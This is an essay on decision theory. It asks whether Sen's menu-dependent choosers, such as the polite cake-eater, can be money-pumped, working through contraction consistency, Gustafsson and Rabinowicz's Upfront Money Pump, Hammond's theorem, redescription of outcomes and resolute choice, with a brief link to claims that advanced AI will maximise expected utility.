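# Can Menu-Dependent Choosers Be Money-Pumped? Sen's Critique and the Claim That Advanced AI Will Maximise Expected Utility

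## Menu-dependent choice, Sen's defence of it, and the money pump

Choice is menu-dependent when the chooser's ranking of two options depends on what else is on offer. The usual example is a polite guest at a tea party who wants as big a slice of cake as possible but never takes the largest on the plate. From a plate with a large, a medium and a small slice (L, M and S), the guest takes M. From a plate with only M and S, the guest takes S, because M is now the largest. In the 1990s the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen used such choosers to argue that economists had misunderstood what makes choices consistent.

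Money-pump arguments are meant to show that certain preferences are irrational because anyone who has them would, in some possible situation, pay for something they could have kept for free. Philosophers use these arguments to defend expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty, and some writers on artificial intelligence have used them to predict that advanced AI systems will behave as that theory prescribes. The polite guest is less vulnerable to a money pump than one might expect of someone whose choice between M and S can be reversed by adding or removing a third slice. Explaining why requires some definitions.

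### Two consistency conditions

A menu is the set of options an agent chooses from. A choice function specifies which option or options the agent may choose from each menu. The guest's choice function gives M for {L, M, S}, S for {M, S}, M for {L, M} and S for {L, S}.

Contraction consistency, which Sen named property alpha, requires that an agent who may choose an option from a large menu may also choose it from any smaller menu that contains it. Someone who takes the apple from an apple, a pear and an orange should still take the apple when the orange is gone. Baccelli (2013), in *Le comportement et le concept de choix*, calls this the weakest of the classical conditions on choice functions and, as a norm, close to irresistible. The guest violates it by choosing M from all three slices but S when L is gone, even though M is still available.

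Because the guest breaches contraction consistency, no ranking of the slices reproduces the guest's choices. This follows from a result that Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002) recall at the start of *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*. If an agent picks exactly one option from every menu, contraction consistency is necessary and sufficient for there to be a single ranking whose top available option the agent always picks. Kalai and colleagues, who credit the second-largest-slice example to Sen, also measure how far such a rule is from having a single ranking. They count the fewest rankings that would cover all the choices if the agent could use different rankings for different menus. A rule that always picks the second-best of N options needs the base-2 logarithm of N, rounded up, which is two rankings for three slices and ten for a thousand.

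Expansion consistency, Sen's property beta, requires that if an agent may choose either of two options from a small menu, then in any larger menu containing it, either both options are permissible or neither is. The guest's choices satisfy this property. Baigent and Gaertner (1996), in *Never Choose the Uniquely Largest*, worked out the guest's rule for plates with ties. The guest takes the second-largest slice if one slice is uniquely largest, and otherwise takes one of the largest. The rule depends only on size, so any two slices that the guest may choose from the same plate must be equally big, and if more slices are added, the guest may still choose either both or neither.

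An agent with a preferential gap violates expansion consistency. Given a gap between an apple and an orange, the agent neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them, and a small improvement to one need not settle the choice. Offered an apple and an orange, the agent may choose either. If the menu also includes the apple plus a dollar, the agent will not choose the plain apple, because the apple plus a dollar is plainly better, but may still choose the orange.

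### Sen's thesis

Economists had a reason to want these conditions to stand on their own. In the revealed-preference tradition, which goes back to Paul Samuelson's 1938 work, theorists start from choices and try to do without a prior notion of utility. The formal results were good enough that some theorists came close to treating rational choice as nothing more than consistency between choices.

Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, called the idea "essentially confused". He argued that nobody can determine whether a choice function is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the agent's objectives, values or norms. Taking M from one plate and S from another are acts, and acts, unlike statements, conflict only given some account of what the agent was trying to do. Taking S over M is a mistake for a guest who simply wants as much cake as possible, but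 the same choices are right for a guest who wants as much as possible without taking the largest slice.

Passing the test also proves little. Kalai and colleagues point out that a single ranking might account for every choice an agent makes, yet an observer who knows the context might find that those choices minimise the agent's well-being. Few people would then call the ranking a satisfying explanation.

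Sen meant the thesis to apply beyond consumer theory. The conditions he lists in *Is the idea of purely internal consistency of choice bizarre?* (online 2012) include the strong independence axiom and the sure-thing principle, which come from the theory of choice under risk and are central to expected utility theory. He also grants there that the practical reasons for using such conditions still hold despite his criticism. He objects to defending or interpreting them without any external reference.

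Baccelli separates two claims that Sen tends to run together in the 1993 paper. One is that no formal condition on choices binds without exception. The other is that such a condition binds only given some assumptions about the agent's preferences. The second claim does not entail the first, since some condition could hold for everyone given those assumptions. Based on a close look at Sen's own cases, Baccelli accepts the second claim and doubts the first. The cases seem the right place to challenge Sen, because they differ a good deal in how much they prove.

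### Three ways a menu can matter

The cake-eater cares whether a slice is the largest, and that depends on which other slices are available. Their choices therefore depend on how each option compares with the others on the menu.

In another of Sen's cases, a slight acquaintance invites someone to tea, and the person would rather go than stay at home. The acquaintance then says there will also be cocaine, and the person stays at home. The tea is the same, but the person has learned something about the host from the longer menu. Sen calls this the epistemic value of the menu.

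The last source is the value of rejecting an option. A person who is fasting declines food when a good meal is available, because fasting, for this person, means turning down a proper meal. If the only food is a meagre portion that would leave the person half-hungry anyway, declining it no longer has the same point, and the person may eat.

Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009), in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, draw a useful distinction between cases like these. A norm against taking the last fruit of its kind cannot be stated without mentioning the menu, and neither can the cake-eater's rule. They call such a criterion menu-dependent. The tea-drinker's criterion, avoiding bad company, can be stated without any menu. What the host offers affects only the person's information about whether the tea party meets it.

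The tea case is therefore a weaker counterexample to contraction consistency than it first appears. Baccelli observes that it depends on the order of events. If the host mentions cocaine first and later withdraws it, the guest has already learned what sort of host this is and will presumably stay at home both times, which does not violate contraction consistency. A choice function does not represent the order in which menus are offered, so the example is closer to ordinary learning. Baccelli also replies to the fasting case, arguing that the person's fundamental choice is between having the full menu and having the poor one, and that choices at that level can satisfy contraction consistency. Neither reply applies to the cake-eater, who learns nothing from the large slice and need not care which plate the host brings out. That makes the cake case the clearest of these counterexamples and the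 one to test against money pumps.

Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, try to bring the cake-eater back into the standard framework by making rational choice conditional on a norm. The agent first removes the options the norm forbids, then takes the best of what remains. Removing L from {L, M, S} leaves M as the biggest slice, and removing M from {M, S} leaves only S, so a single ranking by size explains both choices. Bhattacharyya and colleagues object that this assumes an agent who never breaks the norm, whereas a guest who loves mangoes and has not eaten one for five years might well take the last mango on the tray. They also deny that repairs of this sort, including their own, answer Sen. The theorist has to know the norm to know which options to remove, and that knowledge does not come from the choices.

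### Culmination and comprehensive outcomes

Sen developed the positive side of the view in his 1997 paper *Maximization and the Act of Choice*. He distinguishes a culmination outcome, which is the end result alone, from a comprehensive outcome, which also includes how the result came about, including who chose it and from what options. In one of his examples, a garden party has one especially comfortable chair. A guest may be delighted to sit in it if the host insists, but still decline to rush for it. Whether the guest is led to the chair or rushes to it, the culmination outcome is the same, but the comprehensive outcomes differ because in the second case the guest grabbed the best seat.

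The same paper has a political example, which Baccelli finds clearer than the fasting one. A reader under an authoritarian government can read the official newspaper, read a dissident one, or read nothing. When all three options are available, the reader chooses the official paper. When the government closes the dissident paper, the reader stops reading newspapers, unwilling to let someone else make the choice. If the options are described by their culmination outcomes, the reader's preference between the official paper and nothing has reversed. Comprehensive outcomes distinguish reading the official paper freely from reading it because the censor has left no other, so on that description the preference has not reversed.

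The same treatment applies to the cake-eater. "Eating M" is a culmination outcome, and the guest's attitude to it seems to flip. "Eating M after leaving the largest slice for someone else" and "eating M after taking the largest slice" are comprehensive outcomes, and the guest can rank them, along with the others, in a single stable order. Sen concludes that such a person may be maximising over a richer set of outcomes than economists usually write down. It is harder to say whether we may redescribe outcomes so freely, since with enough detail almost any behaviour can be made consistent.

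### The money pump

Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) introduces the money pump with an academic in 1955 who has been offered contract A, a full professorship at $5,000. The dean also has contract B, an associate professorship at $5,500, and contract C, an assistant professorship at $6,000. The academic prefers A to B and B to C, each time because the extra prestige outweighs a small loss of pay. But C pays a lot more than A, so the academic prefers C to A. The academic pays the dean a $20 bribe to swap A for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. The academic now has the original contract, is $60 poorer, and would pay to swap A for C again.

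In the standard version of the argument, the agent pays only once. It starts with A, swaps A for C, and then swaps C for B, both at no charge. It is then offered A⁻ in exchange for B. A⁻ is a souring of A, which means it is just like A except that it is certainly worse in one respect the agent cares about, such as a dollar less. An agent who prefers A to B should prefer it by some margin, however thin, so there is some A⁻ that the agent still prefers to B. The agent accepts and ends up with A⁻, although it started with A.

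For the loss to count against the agent's preferences, the agent must know the whole series of offers in advance. Losing money to someone with better information is no sign of irrationality. What the agent does with that knowledge depends on how the agent plans, and the literature has names for the main ways:

- A myopic chooser treats each choice as if it were the last.
- A sophisticated chooser predicts its own later choices and works backward from them to decide what to do now.
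- A resolute chooser adopts a plan and follows it even where it would otherwise have chosen differently.

The agent in the standard pump is myopic. Foresight changes the result, though, as the next section shows, it does not end the argument.

Money-pump arguments matter so much to decision theorists because of what they are supposed to establish. Expected utility theory is about prospects, meaning probability distributions over final outcomes. An agent conforms to it if there is some function u, giving each outcome a number, such that the agent ranks prospect X at least as high as prospect Y exactly when the probability-weighted sum of u is at least as great for X as for Y. For prospects with finitely many possible outcomes, four axioms on preferences are enough to guarantee this:

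- Completeness: of any two prospects, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent who ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, ranks A at least as high as C.
- Independence: an agent who prefers A to B also prefers a lottery between A and C to a lottery between B and C at the same odds.
- Continuity: an agent who prefers A to B and B to C prefers some lottery between A and C to B, and prefers B to some other lottery between A and C.

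Sensible people appear to break each of these axioms. Someone breaks completeness if they cannot compare an apple with an orange. They break independence if they prefer a sure $1 million to an even chance of $3 million, but prefer a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. They break continuity if they prefer two candy bars to one but would not accept any risk of sudden death, however small, to get the second. Gustafsson argues that all of these people are irrational. He offers money pumps for the first three axioms and, for continuity, an argument he describes as almost a money pump.

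### The cake-eater has no cycle

The four axioms are conditions on a single ranking of prospects, which is assumed to stay the same whatever else is on the menu. The cake-eater therefore fits them awkwardly. Offered two slices at a time, the guest takes S over M, M over L, and S over L. An observer who inferred the guest's preferences from these choices would get a complete and transitive ranking of S, then M, then L. But the guest takes M when all three slices are on the plate, which this ranking fails to predict.

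The academic's case is different because the academic's pairwise preferences are already cyclic. When A, B and C are all available, each loses to one of the others, so the agent cannot choose an unbeaten option. Gustafsson considers a rule for such agents that rules out an option only if some rival beats both it and everything it beats. In a three-way cycle this rules out nothing, so the agent may choose any of the three.

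| Menu | Cake-eater takes | Menu | Cyclic agent may take |
|---|---|---|---|
| L, M, S | M | A, B, C | A, B or C |
| M, S | S | A, B | A |
| L, M | M | B, C | B |
| L, S | S | A, C | C |

The cyclic agent also breaks contraction consistency, because B is a permissible choice from all three options but not from just A and B. Every agent with a cycle of this kind breaks the condition, since whichever option it takes from the full menu loses in some pair. But the cake-eater breaks it without having a cycle, so knowing only that an agent violates the condition is not enough to tell whether the standard pump would work.

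The money pump does not work on the cake-eater. Suppose the guest is myopic and starts with L. An exploiter offers M for L, then S for M, and the guest accepts both trades. To complete the cycle, the exploiter must get the guest to trade S for L and pay a dollar. The guest refuses, because they prefer S to L even without the charge. A guest who starts with M stops at S after one trade, and a guest who starts with S never trades, so no money changes hands in any of these cases. This assumes that each offer puts exactly two slices before the guest, the one in hand and the one on offer. An exploiter who controls what else is on the plate need not limit the choice to those two.

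## Can a chooser with foresight still be made to pay?

An exploiter who can add and remove the large slice can take money from a short-sighted guest. A guest who foresees the offers avoids this loss in some sequences but not in others. The two sequences below are simple illustrations that do not come from the literature. Both assume that the guest knows every offer in advance and that a dollar or two is too little to change which slice the guest wants.

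### Two pumps for the cake-eater

In the first sequence, the guest starts with S. The exploiter offers L and M as well, and lets the guest keep S, take L, or pay $1 to swap S for M. If the guest buys M, the exploiter removes L and offers to swap M back for S for another $1. A myopic guest pays both times, because the guest wants the second-largest slice available, which is M while L is on offer and S once L is gone. The guest ends up with the original slice and $2 less.

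A sophisticated guest reasons backward from the last offer, a method decision theorists call backward induction. If the guest held M and L were gone, the guest would pay to return to S. Buying M at the start would therefore leave the guest with S and $2 less, which is worse than keeping S. The only other possibility is L, which the guest does not want, so the guest keeps S and pays nothing.

In the second sequence, the guest holds M and the exploiter offers L. The guest can take L, pay $1 to keep M and hear no more offers, or decline both. If the guest declines both, the exploiter withdraws L and offers S in exchange for M, at no charge.

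Backward induction now leads the guest to pay. With only M and S left, the guest would swap M for S, so declining at the start leads to S. Given that later swap, the guest's options at the start are L, S, and M minus a dollar. The guest prefers M while L is available, even after losing a dollar, and so pays. But a guest who refused every offer would keep both M and the dollar.

| | Myopic guest ends with | Sophisticated guest ends with |
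|---|---|---|
| First sequence (starts with S) | S, minus $2 | S |
| Second sequence (starts with M) | S | M, minus $1 |

In the second sequence, foresight costs the guest money. A myopic guest declines the first offer, because M seems safe without it, and later swaps M for S without losing any money. The sophisticated guest pays for protection against their own later choice.

### The Upfront Money Pump

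The second sequence has the same structure as a money pump for cyclic preferences in Gustafsson and Rabinowicz's *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (2020). They designed it after earlier pumps turned out to have problems.

The standard pump fails against a chooser with foresight. The academic knows that if they held B, they would accept the pump's last offer and trade B for the soured A⁻. Trading C for B therefore leads to A⁻, and the academic prefers C to A⁻. So they swap A for C, stop there, and pay nothing.

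Many philosophers concluded that cyclic preferences are safe for sophisticated choosers, who look ahead. According to *Money Pump with Foresight*, Rabinowicz shared that view until 1997, when he found a pump that works on them. The exploiter makes the same offers as before but repeats any offer the academic refuses, up to three offers in all. If the academic refuses the first trade, they will accept it the second time and then trade C for B, ending with B. If they accept it at once, they will go on to trade for B and then for A⁻. They prefer A⁻ to B, so they accept at once and end up paying for the A they started with.

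This argument depends on what the academic would do after refusing the first trade, but if the argument is right, refusing is irrational. Someone who has just chosen irrationally may have reason to doubt their next choices too. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz write that irrational acts "might become a bad habit". Gustafsson shows in *Money-Pump Arguments* that these doubts can change the result. If the academic expects certain later mistakes, each following an earlier one, refusing the first trade becomes the right choice.

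The Upfront Money Pump avoids the problem. The academic holds A, and the dean makes up to three offers. Accepting any of them ends the sequence.

1. The academic can swap A for A⁻, which amounts to giving the dean a dollar.
2. If the academic refuses, they can swap A for B.
3. If they refuse again, they can swap A for C.

The academic would take C at the third offer, since they prefer C to A. The second offer is therefore a choice between B now and C later, and they would take B. The first offer is then a choice between A⁻ now and B later, and they take A⁻. They could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers.

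Every acceptance that backward induction recommends here ends the sequence. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz call such problems BI-terminating, and they can defend the result without assuming anything about how people behave after a mistake. Suppose it were rational to refuse the first offer. The academic would then reach the second offer without having made a mistake. If it were rational to refuse that one too, they would reach the third offer, still without a mistake, and take C. But they prefer B to C, so refusing the second offer would be a mistake, and a rational academic would take B. They also prefer A⁻ to B, so refusing the first offer would be a mistake too. The proof requires only that people who have made no irrational choice so far remain rational, and expect to remain so for as long as they make none.

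The second cake sequence meets the same standard. Suppose it were rational for the guest to decline at the start. The guest would then still be rational at the last choice and would take S. But when L is available, the guest prefers M minus a dollar to S, so declining was not rational. The conclusion that the guest pays therefore does not depend on any doubtful prediction about how irrational people behave.

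Gustafsson and Rabinowicz also extend the pump to take more than a million dollars from an agent whose cyclic preferences persist despite one-cent differences in price. The exploiter adds a long series of later offers, each a cent cheaper than the one before, and the agent accepts the first and most expensive. *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking* (Elga and Gustafsson, 2026) extends the method beyond cyclic preferences to people who favour or avoid bets with unknown odds. This pump, too, works without assuming that rational agents expect to choose rationally after an irrational choice.

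A defender of the academic might reply that keeping A for free was never a real option at the first offer, because the academic could not make their later self refuse B and C. Gustafsson accepts that paying is sensible at that point, but he thinks the argument counts against the preferences, because their cycle prevents the academic from keeping A. The same could be said of the guest, whose later self would give up M as soon as L was gone.

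### Why the argument does not carry over automatically

Backward induction assumes that what is rational at a point in a decision depends only on what can still be reached from there, a principle Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability. When the dean makes the third offer, the academic has already turned down A⁻ and B and can no longer get them, so they have no bearing on the choice between A and C. When the exploiter offers S for M, L is out of reach, so the guest must choose as if it had never been available.

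Separability matters more in the cake case than in the academic's. The guest wants M when L is available and S when it is not, so separability determines which of the two they want at the end. The academic already prefers C to A before the dean makes any offer, so separability only requires them to act on that preference.

Gustafsson's arguments do not settle the matter for Sen's choosers, partly because the axioms he defends concern preferences between two prospects at a time. The guest's pairwise preferences contain no cycle to exploit. The guest's fault, if it is one, is in how their choice from three slices relates to their choices from two.

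Rabinowicz notes this gap when discussing cycles. He defines a preference for one option over another as a judgement about which would be worth choosing if those were the only two. An option could then be worth choosing from three but not from a particular pair. On this account, a cycle may even be harmless when all the options are available together, since the agent may regard each as acceptable. Rabinowicz calls such cycles benign, but he shows that his pump still works on agents who have them.

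An exploiter can therefore make the guest pay only if the guest's attitude to M and S changes partway through. This looks a little like paying to guard against a change of taste, which is not obviously irrational. Someone who expects to crave a cigarette tonight may reasonably pay a friend to hide the packet. But the smoker will have a new craving, whereas the guest changes course because the exploiter took away a slice the guest was never going to eat. An opponent of menu dependence can fairly call this a strange thing to have to insure against. A defender can reply that the guest has followed one rule all along, and that the rule leads to different choices because the plates differ.

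Rabinowicz accepts that an agent with cyclic preferences can be exploited even if it looks ahead, but he denies that any of these pumps is enough to prove the preferences irrational. He thinks showing that they are irrational would take a different argument.

### What counts as the menu

So far the guest has ignored slices that are no longer available. The rule "never take the largest" does not require this, because it covers only a single plate and can be extended to a series of plates in several ways.

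If the menu consists of everything the exploiter has offered so far, L still counts after the exploiter removes it. At the last choice in the second sequence, M is still the second-largest slice the guest has been offered, so the guest keeps it. The guest foresees this, declines to pay at the start, and ends up with M for free. In the first sequence, a guest with this longer memory buys M for a dollar and then refuses to go back to S. This is an ordinary purchase, because the guest wanted M and did not already have it.

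A guest who remembers past offers can still be made to pay in some sequences. In a third illustrative sequence, the exploiter adds L instead of removing it. The guest holds S, and M is on the table. The guest can take M, pay $1 to keep S and hear no more offers, or decline both. If the guest declines, the exploiter brings out L and lets the guest keep S or swap it for M or L at no charge. A guest who counts all offers so far would then take M. At the start, however, they have been offered only M and S, and they want S. They expect to swap S for M later if they decline, so they pay $1 to keep S, although they could have kept it for free by refusing every offer.

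A guest who counts every slice they can still reach as part of the menu avoids this pump. They know at the start that L will be offered, so they already regard M as the second-largest slice and take it. A third kind of guest treats the whole known sequence, past and future, as a single menu, so their ranking of the slices never changes and they avoid both pumps.

| The guest's menu at each point | L removed later (second sequence) | L added later (third sequence) |
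|---|---|---|
| Every slice that can still be reached | Pays $1 | Pays nothing |
| Every slice offered so far | Pays nothing | Pays $1 |
| Every slice in the whole sequence | Pays nothing | Pays nothing |

The last kind of guest can't be money-pumped in any sequence they know in advance, because their ranking is fixed and they never pay for a slice they could have had for free. But they must give up Decision-Tree Separability, since from identical plates they keep M if L was once available and take S if it was not.

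The right reading seems to depend on the purpose of the rule. A guest who wants to avoid looking greedy has already passed up L in front of everyone, so can keep M. A guest who wants to leave the biggest remaining slice for the next person should switch to S, because M is now the biggest slice left. Sen's example does not settle which reading is right, because the guest in it chooses only once.

Some people who discuss money pumps think that appealing to memory misses the point. In the online discussion *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, one participant grants that memory can stop a pump if the agent never faces a new choice, but says this leaves open how to model an agent that is trying to achieve things in the world. The third sequence gives some support to this worry, since a guest who remembers the old offers perfectly can still be exploited with new ones.

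The case for remembering earlier options is stronger when the menu carries information. Sen's tea-drinker stays at home on hearing that the host will also serve cocaine. An exploiter could try to copy the second sequence by asking for a dollar to guarantee an evening at home and threatening that the host will otherwise withdraw the cocaine and renew the invitation to tea. The tea-drinker has no reason to pay, because they already know what the host is like and would turn down the second invitation anyway. In a fair pump they would know about the cocaine before making any choice, and nothing the host did later would reveal anything new.

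### Two general results

The economist Peter Hammond approached the problem without any exploiter. In a theorem from 1988, which Hammond (1991), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, restates, he starts with a rule that specifies the acceptable moves at every choice point of a decision tree. He places three requirements on the rule:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule covers every logically possible finite tree.
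- Consistency: at any choice point, the rule recommends the same moves whether that point is part of a larger tree or the start of a new one.
- Consequentialism: if two trees make the same consequences available, the rule leads to the same chosen consequences in both, whatever the shape of the trees.

In the simplest case, which Hammond gives in *Consequentialism and Bayesian Rationality in Normal Form Games*, the trees contain no chance events, and behaviour that meets the requirements always maximises some complete and transitive ranking of consequences. If the trees include chance events with known probabilities, the ranking must also satisfy independence. If continuity is required as well, the agent maximises expected utility.

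The cake-eater example shows why the theorem rules out menu dependence. Suppose one host offers L, M and S on a single plate, and the guest takes M. A second host first asks whether the guest wants L, and if not, offers M and S. Both hosts offer the same three slices, so consequentialism requires the guest to end up with M both times. But consistency requires the guest to answer the second host's last question as if nothing had come before it, which means taking S over M, so the guest cannot meet both requirements. Hammond's proof uses the same device, a tree that leads to a choice between just two options (Hammond 2022, *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*). An option acceptable in the large set must then be acceptable in the pair, which is contraction consistency applied to pairs.

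A guest who counts only the options they can still reach gets M from one host and S from the other, which violates the consequentialist requirement. Counting the whole sequence gets them M from both hosts but violates consistency. Hammond regards consistency as almost a tautology, because someone who has reached a choice point faces only the rest of the tree. This is much the same idea as Decision-Tree Separability, and a guest who cares about what they passed up will reject both for the same reason. Hammond would count what they passed up as part of the consequences, but that response needs separate examination.

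The theorem also doesn't show that someone who breaks one of the requirements will lose money. No single ranking explains that person's behaviour, but it takes a further argument to show that they are worse off. Hammond writes that such results "do not really justify Bayesian rationality". He thinks they oblige critics of expected utility theory to explain how people should make a series of decisions, not only isolated ones. The ranking may not even describe how the agent thinks. In a comment on Grilo (2026), *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, a forum post about the theorem, Anthony DiGiovanni reads the result as showing only that an observer can describe the agent's behaviour as if it followed a complete ranking.

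Economists have also studied what follows from avoiding money pumps alone, and found that surprisingly little does. Behaviour that satisfies none of the standard consistency conditions can still be invulnerable to money pumps. Such behaviour can even satisfy maximal opportunism, which roughly requires an agent not to pass up available gains for the sake of safety, so the result covers more than agents who avoid being pumped by refusing every trade. Even with maximal opportunism, two further conditions are needed to guarantee that an ordering explains the agent's choices and that those choices obey the sure-thing principle, which tells an agent to ignore whatever two options have in common when comparing them. Anyone arguing from exploitation to expected utility therefore has to defend those extra conditions, or others with the same implications, as well as the claim that rational agents avoid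 being pumped.

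## Two defences: finer descriptions of outcomes, and sticking to a plan

In the second cake sequence, the guest pays $1 to keep M because they know they would otherwise swap it for S once L was gone. A defender of the guest can resist the money-pump argument in two main ways. One is to argue that the dollar bought something the guest could not have had for free. The other is to argue that a guest who sticks to a plan keeps M without paying. In either case, the defender has to address both whether the agent avoids the loss and whether the agent's preferences are rational, and a good answer to one question may not help with the other.

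### Paying for good manners

In Sen's terms, eating M politely (leaving a larger slice for someone else) and eating M greedily (taking the largest slice available) are different comprehensive outcomes. The guest prefers eating M politely to eating S politely, and prefers both to eating M greedily.

Suppose that only slices the guest can still reach count as available. If the guest pays while L is on the table, they eat M politely and are a dollar poorer. If they refuse every offer, they still hold M after L has gone, and so eat it greedily. The guest could never have eaten M politely for free, so the dollar paid for eating it politely instead of greedily.

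The exploiter still has the dollar, though, and could collect another at the next tea party. Redescribing the outcomes supports a more favourable judgement of the preferences behind the payment, but it does not prevent the payment. It also does not excuse the myopic guest in the first sequence, who starts with S eaten politely and ends with the same thing minus $2, though that guest's only fault is a lack of foresight.

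In the third sequence, where the exploiter brings out L later, redescription changes what the guest does. Taking M looked greedy before L appeared, so a guest who counted all the offers made so far paid $1 to keep S. If the same guest ranks comprehensive outcomes, they can see that M will be polite once L appears. They prefer taking M politely to keeping S, so they wait and get M for free.

### Why redescription needs limits

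However, the same method can rationalise any choice function. Suppose each option is described as "x, chosen from menu Y", and let u equal 1 if the agent may choose x from Y, and 0 otherwise. Every permitted choice then maximises u. No conflict can arise, because no option described this way appears on two menus.

The academic with cyclic preferences can use this defence too. In the Upfront Money Pump, they pay for A because they prefer A⁻ to B. They could instead claim to prefer B to "A⁻ when I could have kept A", and refuse to pay. If such descriptions are always legitimate, a ban on cyclic preferences forbids nothing. According to the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, Lara Buchak complains that unlimited redescription trivialises expected utility theory, as do Baccelli and Philippe Mongin, who oppose redescription of every kind.

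Most writers would rather limit redescription than ban it. The philosopher John Broome proposed in 1991 that we distinguish two outcomes exactly when they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson treats two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between getting one for certain and getting the other for certain.

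The two tests give different results if rationality ever requires a preferential gap. Suppose two careers were so unlike each other that no rational person could prefer either or be indifferent between them. Broome's test would count them as one outcome, because no preference between them is rational, whereas Gustafsson's would count them as two, because rationality does not require indifference. Gustafsson departs from Broome for this reason.

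Gustafsson's test has its own puzzle. A coffee drinker may be unable to taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, but able to taste the difference between one and three. Arguably, they should be indifferent between one lump and two, and between two and three. The test then seems to make one lump the same outcome as two, and two the same as three, but one different from three. Gustafsson replies that the drinker can tell one lump from two indirectly, by noticing that one tastes different from three and two does not.

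### Rome, the mountains and cowardice

Gustafsson applies his test to an example of Broome's. Someone would rather stay at home than visit Rome, and would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering. Offered only mountaineering or home, however, they go mountaineering, because staying at home would be cowardly. Turning down Rome is not cowardly. These choices look like a cycle, but the cycle disappears if we split staying at home according to the alternative:

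1. Home, when the only alternative is Rome
2. Rome
3. Mountaineering
4. Home, when the only alternative is mountaineering

Gustafsson accepts this ranking as plausible. He then supposes that the person also prefers mountaineering to home-when-the-only-alternative-is-Rome. That puts item 3 above item 1 and restores the cycle, but an exploiter seems unable to offer a choice between those two outcomes. If mountaineering were on offer, Rome would not be the only alternative to staying home.

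Gustafsson argues that the person may rationally care about being a coward but not about the menu itself. They must therefore be indifferent between staying at home when the only alternative is Rome and staying at home without being a coward, so by the test the two count as one outcome. Someone can also face a choice between mountaineering and staying at home without cowardice, as a climber who has just come back from a harder mountain might. The person prefers home without cowardice to Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to home without cowardice, so the Upfront Money Pump works on them again.

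The money pump works only on people with the extra preference. Someone whose choices really depend on whether an option is cowardly will prefer staying at home, when that isn't cowardly, to mountaineering, so their preferences don't form a cycle. Describing outcomes by the reason the menu matters, rather than by the menu itself, therefore separates people who have such a reason from people who do not.

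A similar test applies to the cake-eater. Suppose the host has insisted that the guest have M, whatever happens to L, so that keeping M would not be greedy even if it were the largest slice left. A guest who cares about manners would then refuse every offer in the second sequence and keep both M and the dollar. If the guest would still swap M for S once L had gone, manners could not explain why. If that guest pays $1 to keep M, they are paying for something they could have had for free.

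### Who decides what may count?

Both tests depend on a judgement about what it is rational to prefer, and nobody can make that judgement from a list of choices alone. This concedes a good deal to Sen, who argued that consistency has no meaning without some standard outside choice. Gustafsson acknowledges that restricting what people may rationally care about departs from a purely formal decision theory, and he cites Broome's argument that the requirements of rationality would have no force without such restrictions. *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2017) similarly argues that standard decision theory assumes the description of a problem already captures everything relevant to the agent, so it provides no way to judge whether the description is legitimate.

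Sen's outside standard is more permissive, however. He would look to the agent's own aims, values and norms, whereas Broome and Gustafsson ask what any rational person may care about. Someone who insists on the second-largest slice even when eating alone has nobody to be polite to, but may be following a norm of their own. Gustafsson's test would probably still require this person to treat M as the same outcome whether or not L is available.

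Schwarz rejects both tests. He points out that even if rationality requires indifference between two outcomes, we can imagine an agent who irrationally prefers one of them. A theorist who has merged the outcomes cannot record that preference. This seems a serious problem for anyone trying to describe or predict what an agent will do, but less serious for Gustafsson, who wants to know which preferences are rational.

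The larger difficulty in the cake-eater's case is that the test largely settles whether the guest is at fault before the exploiter arrives. If manners may count, the guest who pays $1 has made a fair purchase. Otherwise, the guest is already at fault for treating two equivalent outcomes differently, and the money pump only illustrates that fault. The dispute is therefore over what the guest may care about.

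### How a resolute guest keeps M

The other defence keeps the original descriptions of the slices and changes how the guest chooses. In the second sequence, a resolute guest plans to refuse every offer, does so, and keeps both M and the dollar. Unlike the guest in the previous section who treated the whole sequence as one menu, they need not think of L as still on the menu. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* says the obvious strategy is to look over the full decision tree before choosing.

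Verbeek, in *Justifying Rational Choice*, analyses a decision with the same structure as the cake sequence. An agent picks A from A, B and C, but picks C from A and C alone, which violates contraction consistency. The agent can take B now or move on to a choice between A and C. A myopic agent moves on, intending to take A, and ends up with C. A sophisticated agent foresees this and settles for B. A resolute agent moves on and takes A. In the cake sequence, A corresponds to M for free, B to M minus a dollar, and C to S.

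The philosopher Edward McClennen is the best-known advocate of resoluteness. In *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules* (1993), he complains that under the standard theory people can treat a rule only as a "maxim", not as a real constraint on choice, and so end up with a second-best outcome. The guest who pays the dollar ends up with such an outcome, on a small scale.

Verbeek doubts that this settles the matter. We can say that resoluteness gets the agent the best outcome only if we already know that A is best, and all we know is that the agent picks A when B is available and C when B is not. Resoluteness saves the guest a dollar, but whether M is worth keeping at the end depends on whether the guest's earlier or later view of it should prevail.

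### Six ways of being resolute

Gustafsson argues that resoluteness sounds attractive mainly because its defenders leave it vague. He finds six versions in the literature and rejects them all as replies to money-pump arguments. Applied to the guest, they are:

- Counter-preferential: the guest keeps M at the last step even though they would rather have S. Gustafsson objects that it is irrational to choose against one's overall preference at the moment of choice.
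- Revision: adopting the plan changes the guest's preferences, so that they want M at the last step. Gustafsson objects that if agents must abandon their preferences to escape a loss, the original preferences still look irrational.
- Constraint: having adopted the plan, the guest is no longer able to swap M for S. Gustafsson objects that people who adopt plans can still break them.
- Second-order: the guest still prefers S to M, but a higher-level preference for steadfastness moves them to keep M. Gustafsson objects that this preference belongs among the agent's overall preferences, which are the ones the axioms govern.
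- Fine-grained: the guest cares about sticking to the plan, so the outcomes include whether they stuck to it. Gustafsson objects that having once adopted a plan is not in itself a reason to follow it.
- Conservative: the guest follows the plan unless they prefer to depart from it. Gustafsson objects that if an agent does not prefer the plan either, departing from it hardly seems irrational.

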